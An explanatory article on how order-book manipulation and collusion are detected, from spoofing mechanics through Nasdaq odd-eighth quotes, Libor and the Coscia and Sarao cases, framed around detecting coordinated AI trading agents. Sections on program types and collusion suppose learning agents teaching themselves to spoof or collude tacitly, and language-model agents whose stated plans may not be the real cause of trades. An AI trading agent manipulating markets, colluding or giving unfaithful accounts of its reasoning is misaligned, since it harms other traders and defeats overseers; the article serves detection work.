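# What market manipulation surveillance teaches about detecting coordinated AI trading agents

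## How order-book manipulation works and who watches for it

Market manipulation is trading or placing orders in a way that gives other people a false idea of what a security is worth or how many people want it. Exchanges, brokers and regulators all do some surveillance, which means inspecting orders and trades for signs of manipulation. For decades, the traders they inspected were people, or programs whose rules a person had written. Some trading programs now learn a strategy from their own results, and several of them might come to act together without being told to. Whether the old methods can detect this coordination depends on what evidence each kind of misconduct leaves in the records and who holds those records.

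### An order book and a spoof

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Here is one for an invented share:

| Price | Buy orders (shares) | Sell orders (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | 1,300 |
| $10.03 | | 1,000 |
| $10.02 | | 800 |
| $10.00 | 1,000 | |
| $9.99 | 1,200 | |
| $9.98 | 1,500 | |

The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, $10.00 in this example. The best offer is the lowest price a seller will take, $10.02, and the gap between them is the spread. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, here at those two prices, and earns the two cents. Traders can usually see the prices and sizes of the orders in the book but not who placed them.

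Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to make others believe there is demand or supply. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 of these shares and wants to sell. An honest sale at the best bid brings in $10,000. A spoof goes like this:

1. The trader enters a buy order for 10,000 shares at $9.99. Buying interest on display jumps from 3,700 shares to 13,700, against 3,100 on offer. The order sits a cent below the best bid, behind 2,200 shares of other people's orders, so it will probably not trade in the next few moments.
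2. Other traders, many of them programs that predict the next price from the balance of the book, take the order for real demand. Sellers withdraw their offers and post higher ones, and buyers raise their bids. The quotes move to $10.03 and $10.05.
3. The trader sells the 1,000 shares at the new best bid, for $10,030.
4. The trader cancels the 10,000-share order.
5. The apparent demand is gone, and the quotes slide back to $10.00 and $10.02.

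The trader has made $30 more than an honest sale would have brought, at the expense of whoever bought at $10.03. A false sell order might then push the quotes down to $9.97 and $9.99, letting the trader buy the shares back for $9,990. The round trip earns $40, whereas an honest trader who sold and bought back at the original quotes would have lost $20 to the spread. Two hundred such round trips in a day would earn $8,000. The spoofer risks a big seller filling the false buy order between steps 1 and 4.

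*Disruptive Practices Prohibited*, training material from the large US futures exchange operator CME Group, describes the same sequence and a variant in which the real order is already waiting on the other side of the book when the trader enters the false one.

Layering is spoofing with several orders placed at different prices on one side of the book. The trader above might place 2,500 shares at each of $9.99, $9.98, $9.97 and $9.96, which looks more like a crowd of buyers than a single 10,000-share order does. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, sends them monthly feedback on suspicious patterns in their own orders. The guide to that feedback, FINRA's *Potential Manipulation Report*, distinguishes layering by a single participant from a "relationship" version, in which one participant places the false orders and another gets the better price.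 It uses "quote spoofing" for the specific kind of spoofing in which the false order narrows the spread. In the book above, the trader might bid $10.01, wait for other buyers to join at that price, cancel the bid, and sell to them. The false order need not be large, because it works by briefly being the best price.

Wash trading is trading with oneself or a partner so that volume rises without a real change in ownership. The trader sells 1,000 shares at $10.01 from one account and buys them with another, then does the same in the other direction. Ten rounds of these two trades add 20,000 shares to the day's reported volume and leave the holdings where they started. Because every order is executed, a search through cancellations would find nothing, and it is more useful to know who controls the two accounts. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, treats wash sales and pre-arranged trades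 as forms of market manipulation, and has warned investors that such trades can backfire even when the aim is a tax advantage.

### Why a cancelled order proves nothing by itself

Flagging every trader who cancels a lot of orders would flag a large part of the market. *Trade to Order Volume Ratios* (2013), an analysis by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared the number of shares traded with the number displayed in orders on US exchanges. For ordinary company stocks, the quarterly averages between October 2012 and June 2013 ranged from 3.2% to 3.7% of displayed shares. For exchange-traded products, which mostly track a basket of other securities, they were about 0.2%, or one share traded for every 500 displayed.

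These figures are old, and they don't separate market makers from other traders. But the reason for the cancellations points to market makers. The SEC staff explained that when prices in the basket change, traders cancel their standing orders and post new ones, whether or not anyone trades. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) gives a similar account of market making in general. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an obvious interest in the question, but a simple calculation supports its account. A firm that quotes 1,000 shares on each side and revises both quotes once a second displays about 47 million shares over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. If it trades 100,000 of them, it has cancelled 99.8% of what it displayed.

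Speed is no better as a sign. In the SEC's *Conditional Frequency* data for large US stocks in the last quarter of 2025, about 57% of cancellations came within 100 milliseconds of the order and 76% within a second. Nor is a lopsided quote. CME Group allows a trader to offer to buy far more than the same trader offers to sell, provided both orders are there to trade. It even allows stop orders, which trigger only if the price reaches a set level, from traders who hope the price never will. What its rule forbids is entering an order with the intent to cancel it before execution, and an order record has no field for intent. (How courts and regulators infer it is a matter for a later section.)

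Surveillance software looks for a repeated combination of events: large orders on one side of the order book, a smaller execution on the other, and cancellation of the large orders straight afterwards. Each of these events is common in honest trading. FINRA does not require them to occur in exactly that order, and it counts how many times a pattern recurs during the month.

### Who watches

An exchange sees every order that reaches its own book and knows which member firm sent it. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes US exchanges as "self-regulatory organizations" that must enforce securities law and their own rules against their members. But a trader can place deceptive orders on one exchange and sell on another. FINRA (2026) counts 29 registered exchanges, roughly 40 alternative trading systems (venues that match orders without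 being exchanges) and hundreds of brokers that fill customers' orders from their own holdings, and argues that no single market can put together the whole record.

A broker's view is narrow in a different way. The broker knows the customer's name, and often the customer's history and other accounts, but sees only the orders that pass through its own systems. In its monthly reports, FINRA tells a firm when the firm's orders formed half of a two-firm layering pattern, but identifies the other firm only by a random number that stays the same from month to month. The firm can therefore tell when it is repeatedly paired with the same firm, but cannot see what that firm did.

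US regulators try to connect activity across brokers and markets mainly through the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database to which exchanges and brokers report where each order began, where it went, and whether it was changed, traded or cancelled. Software links these events into one history per order. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC. An older system of requests to brokers, the "electronic blue sheets", covers only executed trades, so it is little use against spoofing. The blue sheets still include customers' names, but under a January 2026 amendment the CAT no longer has to. An official can therefore use the CAT to follow one numbered customer across brokers and markets, but must ask the brokers separately who that customer is. As of April 2026, the SEC was reviewing the design, cost and privacy of the whole system.

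The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has built something similar on a smaller scale. According to the FCA's *Market integrity and strategic approach*, its systems combine orders in the same stock from different platforms, and they received around 150 million order reports a day in 2019.

### From alert to case

When a surveillance system at a British broker raises an alert, someone in compliance usually reviews the orders, the client and the market at the time, then closes the alert or escalates it. The firm's thresholds largely determine which alerts are raised. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022), a newsletter on what the regulator had seen at small and medium-sized firms, criticised the use of one threshold for everything. A price move that is remarkable in a government bond may be routine in a small company's shares, so a common threshold either misses unusual moves in the bond or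 produces too many alerts about the shares. Some firms did not monitor cancelled and amended orders at all, so they could not detect spoofing.

Once the firm has a reasonable suspicion, it must send the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report, or STOR, without delay. The FCA reminded firms that they may reach this point before they finish their own investigation. The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), an answer to a freedom-of-information request, describes what happens next. Staff assess every STOR, aiming to do so within 30 days, and generally either close it or open a preliminary review to gather more information. The average time from receipt to the end of that process was 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. The FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open on 30 September 2025.

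A few suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) become full investigations. Chambers (2025), one of the FCA's two heads of enforcement, said that over 70% of its current market abuse investigations began with a STOR. Most STORs concern insider dealing, a form of market abuse in which people trade on confidential information. Of the 3,806 STORs that the FCA received in 2025, only 679 concerned manipulation. Manipulation is more common in "market observations", a separate and smaller stream of reports. The FCA received 302 of those in 2025, and nearly 200 were about manipulation, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). This may be because anyone watching the order book can see a spoof, whereas insider dealing tends to show up only in the trader's own account.

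In Germany, exchanges play a larger part at this stage. More than half of the formal manipulation investigations that BaFin opened in 2017 began with referrals from trading surveillance units, which monitor trading on the exchanges.

France offers the clearest example of how few alerts lead to investigations. Its market regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), reported that its system raised about 36,000 alerts a year for all types of market abuse, including manipulation. Staff turned just over 500 of these into in-depth analyses and around 30 into investigations, or about one investigation for every 1,200 alerts (AMF, 2017). The AMF opened 36 investigations of all kinds in 2025, so the number does not seem to have grown much. The figures don't show how many of the discarded alerts were real manipulation, or how much manipulation raised no alert.

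### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector can produce a ratio close to 1,200 to one, because manipulation is rare.

The detection rate is the share of manipulative activity that raises an alert. A false alert is one raised by legitimate trading. Suppose a detector monitors 1,000,000 account-days (an account-day is one account on one day of trading), of which 100 are manipulative. It catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

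- Correct alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- All alerts: 10,089

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is right. In general, if *p* is the share of account-days that are manipulative, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of legitimate account-days that the detector flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in 10,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the detection rate therefore makes little difference, because a detector that caught all 100 manipulative account-days would still produce 9,999 false alerts. Cutting *f* to 0.1% helps much more, raising the share of correct alerts to about 8%. For half of the alerts to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one mistake in 11,000 legitimate account-days. At fifteen minutes per alert, reviewing the original 10,089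 alerts would take about 2,500 hours.

A spoofer who makes $40 each time has to spoof often, so looking for repeated alerts should help. If false alerts were independent from day to day, an honest account would have only a one-in-a-million chance of triggering them on three given days in a row. The actual chance is higher because a market maker whose strategy triggers the detector on Monday will probably trigger it on Tuesday too, for the same innocent reason.

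Figures from real firms are scarce and easy to misread. Lambert (2025), in *Survey Sees Compliance "Alert Fatigue"*, reported that 70% of respondents from 20 banks and brokers had "false positive rates" above 25%. This probably refers to the share of alerts that were false (99% in the example above), not the share of honest trading that the software flagged (1%). The sample is small, and one of the two firms behind the survey, Eventus, sells surveillance software.

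### Three sorts of program

A fixed-rule algorithm follows rules a programmer wrote, such as raising the bid by a cent when displayed buy orders exceed sell orders three to one. The programs misled by the false order in the example could be that simple. If a fixed-rule program spoofs, somebody wrote the spoof into its code, where an investigator can look for it.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, such as the state of the book and the shares it holds, and picks an action: buy, sell, post an order, cancel one. It then receives a number, the reward, which in trading is usually profit. Early on, many of its choices are close to random. Suppose it happens to post a large buy order, sell at $10.03 and cancel, and so earns $30 more than from a plain sale.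 A simple learning rule moves its estimate of what this sequence is worth a tenth of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

The estimate rises from $0 to $3 after the first success and to $5.70 after the second, and the agent chooses the sequence more and more often. Practical methods also have to credit the false order for the later profit, because the order earns nothing when the agent posts it and the money comes only with the sale. The agent can learn to spoof without anyone having written a rule for it or wanted it.

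A language-model agent is built on a model trained on large amounts of text. It receives instructions and market information as text and trades by calling software tools. Its strategy can change with its instructions or with a written record of past results, even if nobody retrains the model. It may also write out a plan before it acts, which an investigator can read, though the plan may not be the real cause of the trade.

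### Manipulation, collusion and herding

A single manipulator's bait orders, sale and cancellation all appear in one trader's order records. If two accounts divide these steps, each account's record may look harmless, so the investigator needs both records and some link between their owners.

Collusion is coordination among traders who would otherwise compete, and it doesn't require false orders. Suppose two market makers, A and B, split all the trading in the share from the table, with the public buying 10,000 shares a day and selling 10,000. At a spread of two cents, A and B make $100 each a day. At four cents they make $200 each, if volume holds up. But B could then quote three cents, take all the business and make $300. The four-cent spread can last only if something keeps B from undercutting A.

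Explicit collusion involves an agreement, or at least communication, such as a call, a chat message, or a signal both sides understand. The best evidence is the message itself or testimony from someone who took part.

In tacit collusion, A and B make no agreement and exchange no messages. B holds back because undercutting has led to losses before, or would. If B undercuts and A responds by dropping to two cents and staying there, B makes $300 on the first day and $100 on each day after that. By the third day B has earned $500, when it would have earned $600 by holding back. Two learning agents could arrive at this behavior by trial and error. Any evidence would be in how each agent responds to the other, especially after one undercuts.

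Herding is similar trading that arises because traders use similar data or models, not because they restrain one another. A and B might both widen their spreads to four cents because the volatility forecast they both bought went up. On a chart of spreads, this can look identical to collusion. But in herding, B would undercut A if that were profitable, and A would not punish B for it. An investigator trying to establish herding would look for the common input and check whether the spread narrows when the forecast comes down.

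## Statistical tests for collusion among Nasdaq dealers and Libor banks, 1994–2012

In the early 1990s, most US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, customers usually traded with a dealer that bought and sold from its own holdings. Competition between dealers was supposed to keep spreads narrow.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. With bids and offers both on even eighths, the narrowest possible spread was 25 cents, twice the minimum the pricing system allowed. Buying 1,000 shares and immediately selling them therefore cost at least $250 instead of $125.

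The study worked as a collusion screen, a statistical test that picks out markets whose behaviour fits collusion and merits investigation. Competing dealers should use every available fraction, because an eighth is the smallest amount by which they can beat a rival's price. Christie and Schultz considered other explanations for the unused fractions. Trading activity and the usual influences on spreads didn't account for them, and neither did the economist Lawrence Harris's theory that traders prefer coarse prices because they shorten negotiation. But Christie and Schultz had only price data, and no evidence of an agreement among dealers.

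### The last week of May 1994

Newspapers reported on 26 May 1994 that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding odd-eighth quotes. The next day, dealers in several of the largest stocks began to use them. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that spreads in these stocks fell by nearly 50%, and that almost all the dealers in Microsoft and Apple switched together.

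Comparing Apple with itself a day earlier gave better evidence than comparing the 70 stocks with the other 30. The two groups of stocks could have differed in some way nobody had measured. An unmeasured difference was much less likely to explain the change in Apple, because the company and its dealers were the same on both days and the cost of trading its shares had not halved overnight.

The newspaper reports may not have caused the switch. The SEC found that about 100 traders had met at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns on 24 May, two days before the reports appeared. The head of their trade association urged them to narrow spreads or face regulation. Officials of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, which ran and policed Nasdaq, showed slides naming stocks with wide spreads and warned that companies might leave for the New York Stock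 Exchange. The trader who first narrowed Apple's spread testified that the meeting was the reason. Traders at the firm that first narrowed Microsoft's spread cited a recent stock split, which lowers the price of each share and might justify a narrower spread in that one stock.

An NASD rule also partly explains why the dealers narrowed their spreads together. It barred any dealer from quoting a spread more than 25 percent wider than the three narrowest in the same stock. Once three dealers had cut theirs from 75 cents to 50, all the others had to come down to 62.5 cents or less. Some cut further out of anger. One trader said on a recorded call that narrowing Cisco's spread was a way to get back at the firm that had narrowed Microsoft's. So fewer dealers independently decided to compete than the speed of the switch suggests. Even so, the old spreads had evidently been wider than costs required,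 since a meeting or a newspaper story doesn't make it cheaper to deal in shares.

### What the tapes added

The Justice Department opened an investigation that summer and set out its findings in *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), a civil case against 24 dealers. Unlike Christie and Schultz, its investigators had a record of each dealer's own quotes, and in it they found a rule behind the missing fractions. A dealer whose own bid and offer were 75 cents or more apart quoted only in even eighths. To use an odd eighth, the dealer first had to narrow that gap.

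Suppose three dealers quote as follows:

| Dealer | Bid | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19½ | $20¼ |
| 2 | $19¾ | $20½ |
| 3 | $20 | $20¾ |

Each dealer has a spread of 75 cents, and the best bid and best offer are 25 cents apart. If dealer 3 wants to buy more shares, it would naturally bid $20⅛. Under the convention, it would also be expected to cut its offer to $20⅝, and so risk having to sell shares when it wanted to buy them. Most dealers in that position did not quote the odd eighth. The SEC, which ran a parallel inquiry, calculated that before May 1994 more than 90% of US Nasdaq stocks priced above $10 followed the convention.

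Dealers did much of their business by telephone, and 14 firms routinely taped their traders to settle disputes. The Department of Justice listened to about 4,500 hours of the tapes. On one, two trading assistants agreed that they would like to quote odd eighths but would give that up to keep profits "nice and lofty". On another, a trader complained that someone at another firm was quoting in eighths and "embarrassing your firm". Traders testified that they had made or received such calls, and that new recruits learned the convention as professional ethics. Some dealers refused to trade with firms that broke it, or filled orders elsewhere at worse prices.

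The dealers knew they were passing up individual gains, expected their rivals to do the same, and put pressure on those who didn't. A chart of quotes could not have shown this, and it means herding can't fully explain their behavior. Their behavior also didn't fit the usual picture of a cartel. The Department of Justice found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and no witness could say how the practice, which was at least 30 years old, had begun. The Department still argued that the convention had become an agreement. It cited the pressure as well as the uniform quotes, which it described as "some--but not conclusive--evidence" on their own. The evidence of pressure varied considerably from firm to firm.

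Kaplan (2001) reports in *Antitrust as a Public-Private Partnership* that investors who sued in May 1994 quickly obtained a court order that stopped the firms from erasing and reusing their tapes. Kaplan, one of the investors' lead lawyers, has an interest in stressing their role, but the dates support the claim that they acted first. He also describes an early experiment in which the lawyers created a deviation instead of waiting for one to turn up in the records. They arranged for a few independent-minded dealers to quote odd eighths, then monitored the calls that followed.

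The NASD could have investigated years earlier. It held the quote data, and members of its trading committee had discussed the convention and the phone calls in June 1990 but decided it was a matter for a trade association. In a June 1992 memo, a senior official noted that the average spread had risen from 22.6 cents to 36.9 cents in about three years, and blamed this partly on peer pressure. The SEC concluded that the NASD had worried mainly about losing companies to rival exchanges.

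### The innocent explanations

Many economists at first thought Christie and Schultz were wrong, and some of these critics worked for the dealers. The critics' explanations deserve attention because investigators will hear similar ones whenever a statistical screen produces a suspicious result.

Nasdaq dealers avoided odd eighths more than a preference for round numbers would normally explain. Merton Miller and four colleagues found that prices clustered in several foreign markets too, but clustering normally means that traders use some fractions less often, and Nasdaq dealers had almost abandoned half of them. The same dealers traded the same stocks on Instinet, a private electronic system where orders were anonymous. For ten heavily traded stocks that almost never showed an odd eighth on Nasdaq, the Department of Justice found that dealers used odd eighths on Instinet 40% to 50% of the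 time. The average trade was of similar size in both places. Dealers were evidently willing to use odd eighths when rivals couldn't see who was quoting them. But anonymity wasn't the only difference, because Instinet quotes also left the public Nasdaq price unchanged and so didn't oblige other dealers to give their customers a better deal.

An NASD executive told the Los Angeles Times (*Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms*, 1994) that many Nasdaq stocks were more volatile and less actively traded than stocks on the big exchanges, which would make them more expensive to trade. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) tested this explanation with companies that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. If the stocks themselves were expensive to trade, their spreads should have stayed wide after the move. Instead, the spreads customers actually paid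 fell sharply and at once in stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, with no comparable fall in the others. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, but the test is a good one because it follows the same company across two markets.

Nasdaq dealers could easily watch one another. Every quote appeared on a shared screen with the dealer's name, so a dealer who deviated could get a phone call within minutes. Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation* summarises work for the defendants that underestimated this. The work found collusion "extraordinarily unlikely", partly because the average stock had 11 dealers, some had more than 50, and new firms could enter easily.

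Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed out that brokers sent orders to preferred dealers regardless of what those dealers were quoting. A preferred dealer matched the best quoted price, so a rival who improved that price won little extra business and cut every dealer's profit.

Of the four, this explanation has held up best. The SEC described the same arrangement and treated it as a reason why dealers wanted to enforce the convention. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) combined the two views in a model. In the model, competition need not push spreads down to cost, and dealers can coordinate on wider spreads by avoiding odd fractions. Godek's account explains sudden changes less well, because it treats the choice of fractions as a stable result of each stock's characteristics. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth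 quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) examined 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took no more than a day, and spreads changed sharply with it.

### Settlements and new rules

The 24 dealers settled with the Justice Department in 1996 without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed to record and listen to traders' calls for at least 3.5% of the traders' hours on the desk, though no firm had to monitor more than 70 hours a week, and to hand over suspicious calls. Under the settlement, parallel conduct alone could not establish a breach.

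*$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd* (CBS News) reports that a judge approved a $1.03 billion settlement between investors and 37 firms, which denied wrongdoing. It was then the largest civil antitrust settlement in history. The SEC (1999) later fined 28 firms more than $26 million in total and suspended 51 people, mostly over fraud and other violations in their market making. It had already censured the NASD, which promised to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance, including a record tracking each order from receipt to execution.

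New trading rules targeted the convention more directly. From January 1997, the best prices that dealers posted on systems such as Instinet had to count towards the public Nasdaq quote, so dealers could no longer show each other one price and the public a worse one. However, dealers seem to have kept some of their old habits. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that they were still more willing to quote odd fractions when they could do so anonymously.

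Spreads had begun to narrow before the new rules took effect. In the Justice Department's sample of 224 large stocks, the average spread fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996. The share of stocks in which dealers avoided odd eighths at least 99% of the time fell from nearly 70% to about 15%. These slower changes are weaker evidence than the switch in May 1994, because many other things can change in two years.

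### Screening Libor

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark used to set payments on loans and financial contracts around the world. It was calculated from the rates at which a panel of banks said each day they could borrow, rather than from actual trades. In 2008, the dollar rate was the average of the middle eight of 16 submissions. A bank might understate its rate to look healthy in a crisis, or misstate it in either direction because a small move in Libor could make money for its traders.

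In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' Libor submissions with the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default. When a bank looks riskier, this insurance costs more, and the bank's borrowing rate should rise too. Several banks had submitted rates well below what the swaps implied. The newspaper acknowledged that this did not prove the banks were lying.

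In *Libor manipulation?*, first circulated in August 2008, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues (2012) compared Libor with other short-term rates, then examined each bank's submissions. Some patterns in the individual submissions looked odd, but they judged the evidence inconsistent with a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate. One oddity was that the banks' submissions had been nearly identical until August 2007, when they suddenly spread apart. Unlike the Nasdaq switch, this break had an obvious innocent cause, because the credit crisis began that month and the banks' real borrowing costs diverged.

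Messages that emerged later gave much clearer evidence. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal* reproduces an exchange in which a Barclays trader asked the bank's rate submitter to set three-month Libor as high as possible. The submitter offered 5.37%, and the trader replied that 5.36% would do. Barclays settled with US and UK regulators in June 2012 for about $450 million. *Lessons from LIBOR for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* (Abrantes-Metz and Sokol, 2012) dates the conduct to 2005–2009.

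The exchange also helps explain why the screens had difficulty detecting manipulation. If a bank's submission was among the middle eight, raising it by 0.01 percentage points moved Libor by an eighth of that. On a $1 billion contract, this was worth about $3,100 over three months. A trader with a large enough position would want that change, but a comparison with default-swap prices is far too coarse to detect it. Because the exchange took place inside one bank, it shows an attempt to manipulate the benchmark but not collusion between competitors. To show collusion, investigators needed messages between banks. Even clear messages did not settle every legal question. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, because the judge had misdirected the jury.

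*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, a later study with more data and the benefit of hindsight, found a stronger statistical pattern in submissions from 2001 to 2012. It found signs that banks manipulated their submissions both to profit from trades and to look creditworthy. The signs were stronger at banks that regulators later punished, and they disappeared at all banks after the investigations began in 2010. As with Nasdaq, the most informative statistical evidence was a change in behaviour once people knew they were being watched. A trading program that learns only from prices would not react to a newspaper story or a subpoena. To see a similar change, an investigator might have to disturb the market deliberately, as the Nasdaq lawyers did with their odd-eighth quotes. A later section covers such tests.

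## The spoofing ban and the first detectors, 2010–2016

In the early 1990s, a Nasdaq dealer's quote stayed up long enough for a rival to telephone and complain. By 2010, programs were entering and cancelling orders within thousandths of a second, and other programs were reacting almost as fast. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) measured how quickly orders on Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey responded to changes in a futures price in Chicago. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.) In May 2010, the first responses came after seven or eight milliseconds, about twice the time light needs to travel that distance.

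A trader with a fast program could mislead the market with orders that nobody had time to accept. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, did this in copper futures in 2011. In one cycle, his program offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market. It then entered large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid $3.2750 for five contracts, entered orders to sell 184 contracts at $3.2770 and $3.2765, bought the five, and cancelled the rest. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second and, at 25,000 pounds of copper per contract, earned $62.50.

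The completed trades showed only five contracts sold and five bought back for a little less, which is what every market maker hopes to do. The deception was entirely in orders that never traded, so to find it, investigators needed a record of every order, including its size, its price, and when the trader cancelled it.

### The 2010 ban

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in July 2010, in section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that rewrote much of US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The section defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The only meaningful reference to the provision in Congress's records is one senator's remark that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, had asked for more power over disruptive trading.

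Under the older law on manipulation, the CFTC had to prove that a trader had caused an artificial price. The new ban turns on what the trader intended when placing the order, so a spoof that fails to move the price still breaks it. This made cases easier to win, but it put all the weight on something no order record contains. The CFTC's guidance of May 2013 offered no numerical test. According to Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015), the regulator would look at the facts and circumstances of each case. (European law approaches intent differently, as a later section explains.)

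The CFTC brought its first case under the ban in July 2013, against Coscia's firm, Panther Energy Trading. A lawyers' note on Mondaq predicted more such cases, because the CFTC now needed to show only "some degree" of intent to cancel, rather than an accident. In October 2014, prosecutors charged Coscia himself in the first criminal case under the ban, which required them to prove his intent beyond reasonable doubt.

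### How Coscia's numbers showed his intent

Coscia had started in August 2011 and continued for about ten weeks. In that time his programs entered more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal decision that upheld the conviction, set out the trading statistics in detail. The most telling was the share of orders that traded:

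| Exchange | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| CME Group | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-speed traders cancel 98% of their orders and argued that cancelling therefore proved nothing. That overall rate doesn't explain why Coscia cancelled small and large orders at different rates. A compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. A market maker that cancels 98% of its orders cancels large and small ones alike. Of the traders the exchange examined for that period, only Coscia had completely different rates for small and large orders.

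As a second measure of the same imbalance, an expert divided the average size of Coscia's orders by the average size of his trades. The result was 1,592%, so his average order was about 16 times as big as his average trade. For other traders, the figure was between 91% and 264%. This ratio is useful because honest cancellation barely affects it. If a trader enters a hundred orders for ten contracts each and only two trade, the average order and the average trade are both ten contracts.

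Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders from other high-speed traders. Over two months, he accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent crude oil futures on Intercontinental Exchange.

These figures showed that Coscia's large orders hardly ever traded. To show that he had planned this, prosecutors called Jeremiah Park, who had written the two programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted something that worked "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds, when somebody filled part of a large order, or when the small order had traded in full. These conditions left almost no way for a large order to trade, and the few that did were mostly accidents of timing.

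Coscia said that he had placed real orders, which anyone could have accepted, and that he had noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. His lawyers also argued that the ban was too vague, since many lawful orders come with conditions. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, is canceled unless all of it trades at once. The court replied that a trader who enters such an order hopes it will trade, while Coscia intended from the start to cancel his large orders.

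The distinction is workable but hard to see in the data alone. A market maker might also cancel a quote as soon as somebody fills part of it, because a sudden fill can mean the price is about to move. The judges acknowledged that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, and relied on all of it together. The jury had convicted Coscia in 2015 after a seven-day trial, though nobody can say whether it would have done so on the statistics alone. He received three years in prison.

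### Sarao and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and recovered nearly all of it by 3 p.m. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on CME Group's Chicago exchange. During the crash, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, then returned to $39.51.

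Staff of the SEC and the CFTC published their explanation that September. As TraderPlanet quotes it, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to make up 9% of trading. When volume rose, partly because high-speed traders were buying and selling among themselves, the program sold faster. Buyers withdrew, and the fall spread to individual shares. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

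The exchange operator CME Group disagreed, saying in a reply reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010) that the fund's orders were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the figure is correct. Neither side mentioned Navinder Singh Sarao, who was trading E-minis from his home in the United Kingdom.

FBI agent LaBerta (2015) described Sarao's main method in *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Sarao's software entered four to six sell orders at once, typically for 400 to 600 contracts each, in a market where the average order was for seven. The lowest order was usually two or three ticks above the best offer (a tick is the smallest price step). Whenever the market moved, the software moved the orders too, so they stayed close enough to be visible but too far to trade. Meanwhile, Sarao sold contracts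 and bought them back at a slightly lower price.

On the day of the crash, he kept these orders in the book from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., New York time. His software replaced or amended them more than 19,000 times, and none traded. They made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. He made about $879,000 that day, and about $40 million from E-minis between 2010 and 2014.

### Six years of warnings

CME Group and Sarao's broker knew about his cancelled orders long before prosecutors charged him. The exchange contacted him in March 2009 about orders he was entering and cancelling before the market opened. In March 2010, it told his broker that other traders had tried to accept his orders and received 1,613 rejections in five minutes because the orders had already gone. The broker's compliance staff found that he was deleting "a huge amount of orders a second" and identified the program he was using.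 Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-speed traders did all day.

CME Group then sent him a letter, dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, reminding him that orders must be genuine. He told his broker that he had called the exchange and told its staff to "kiss my ass". Two months later, the German exchange Eurex asked whether he cancelled orders automatically, and he replied that he did everything by hand.

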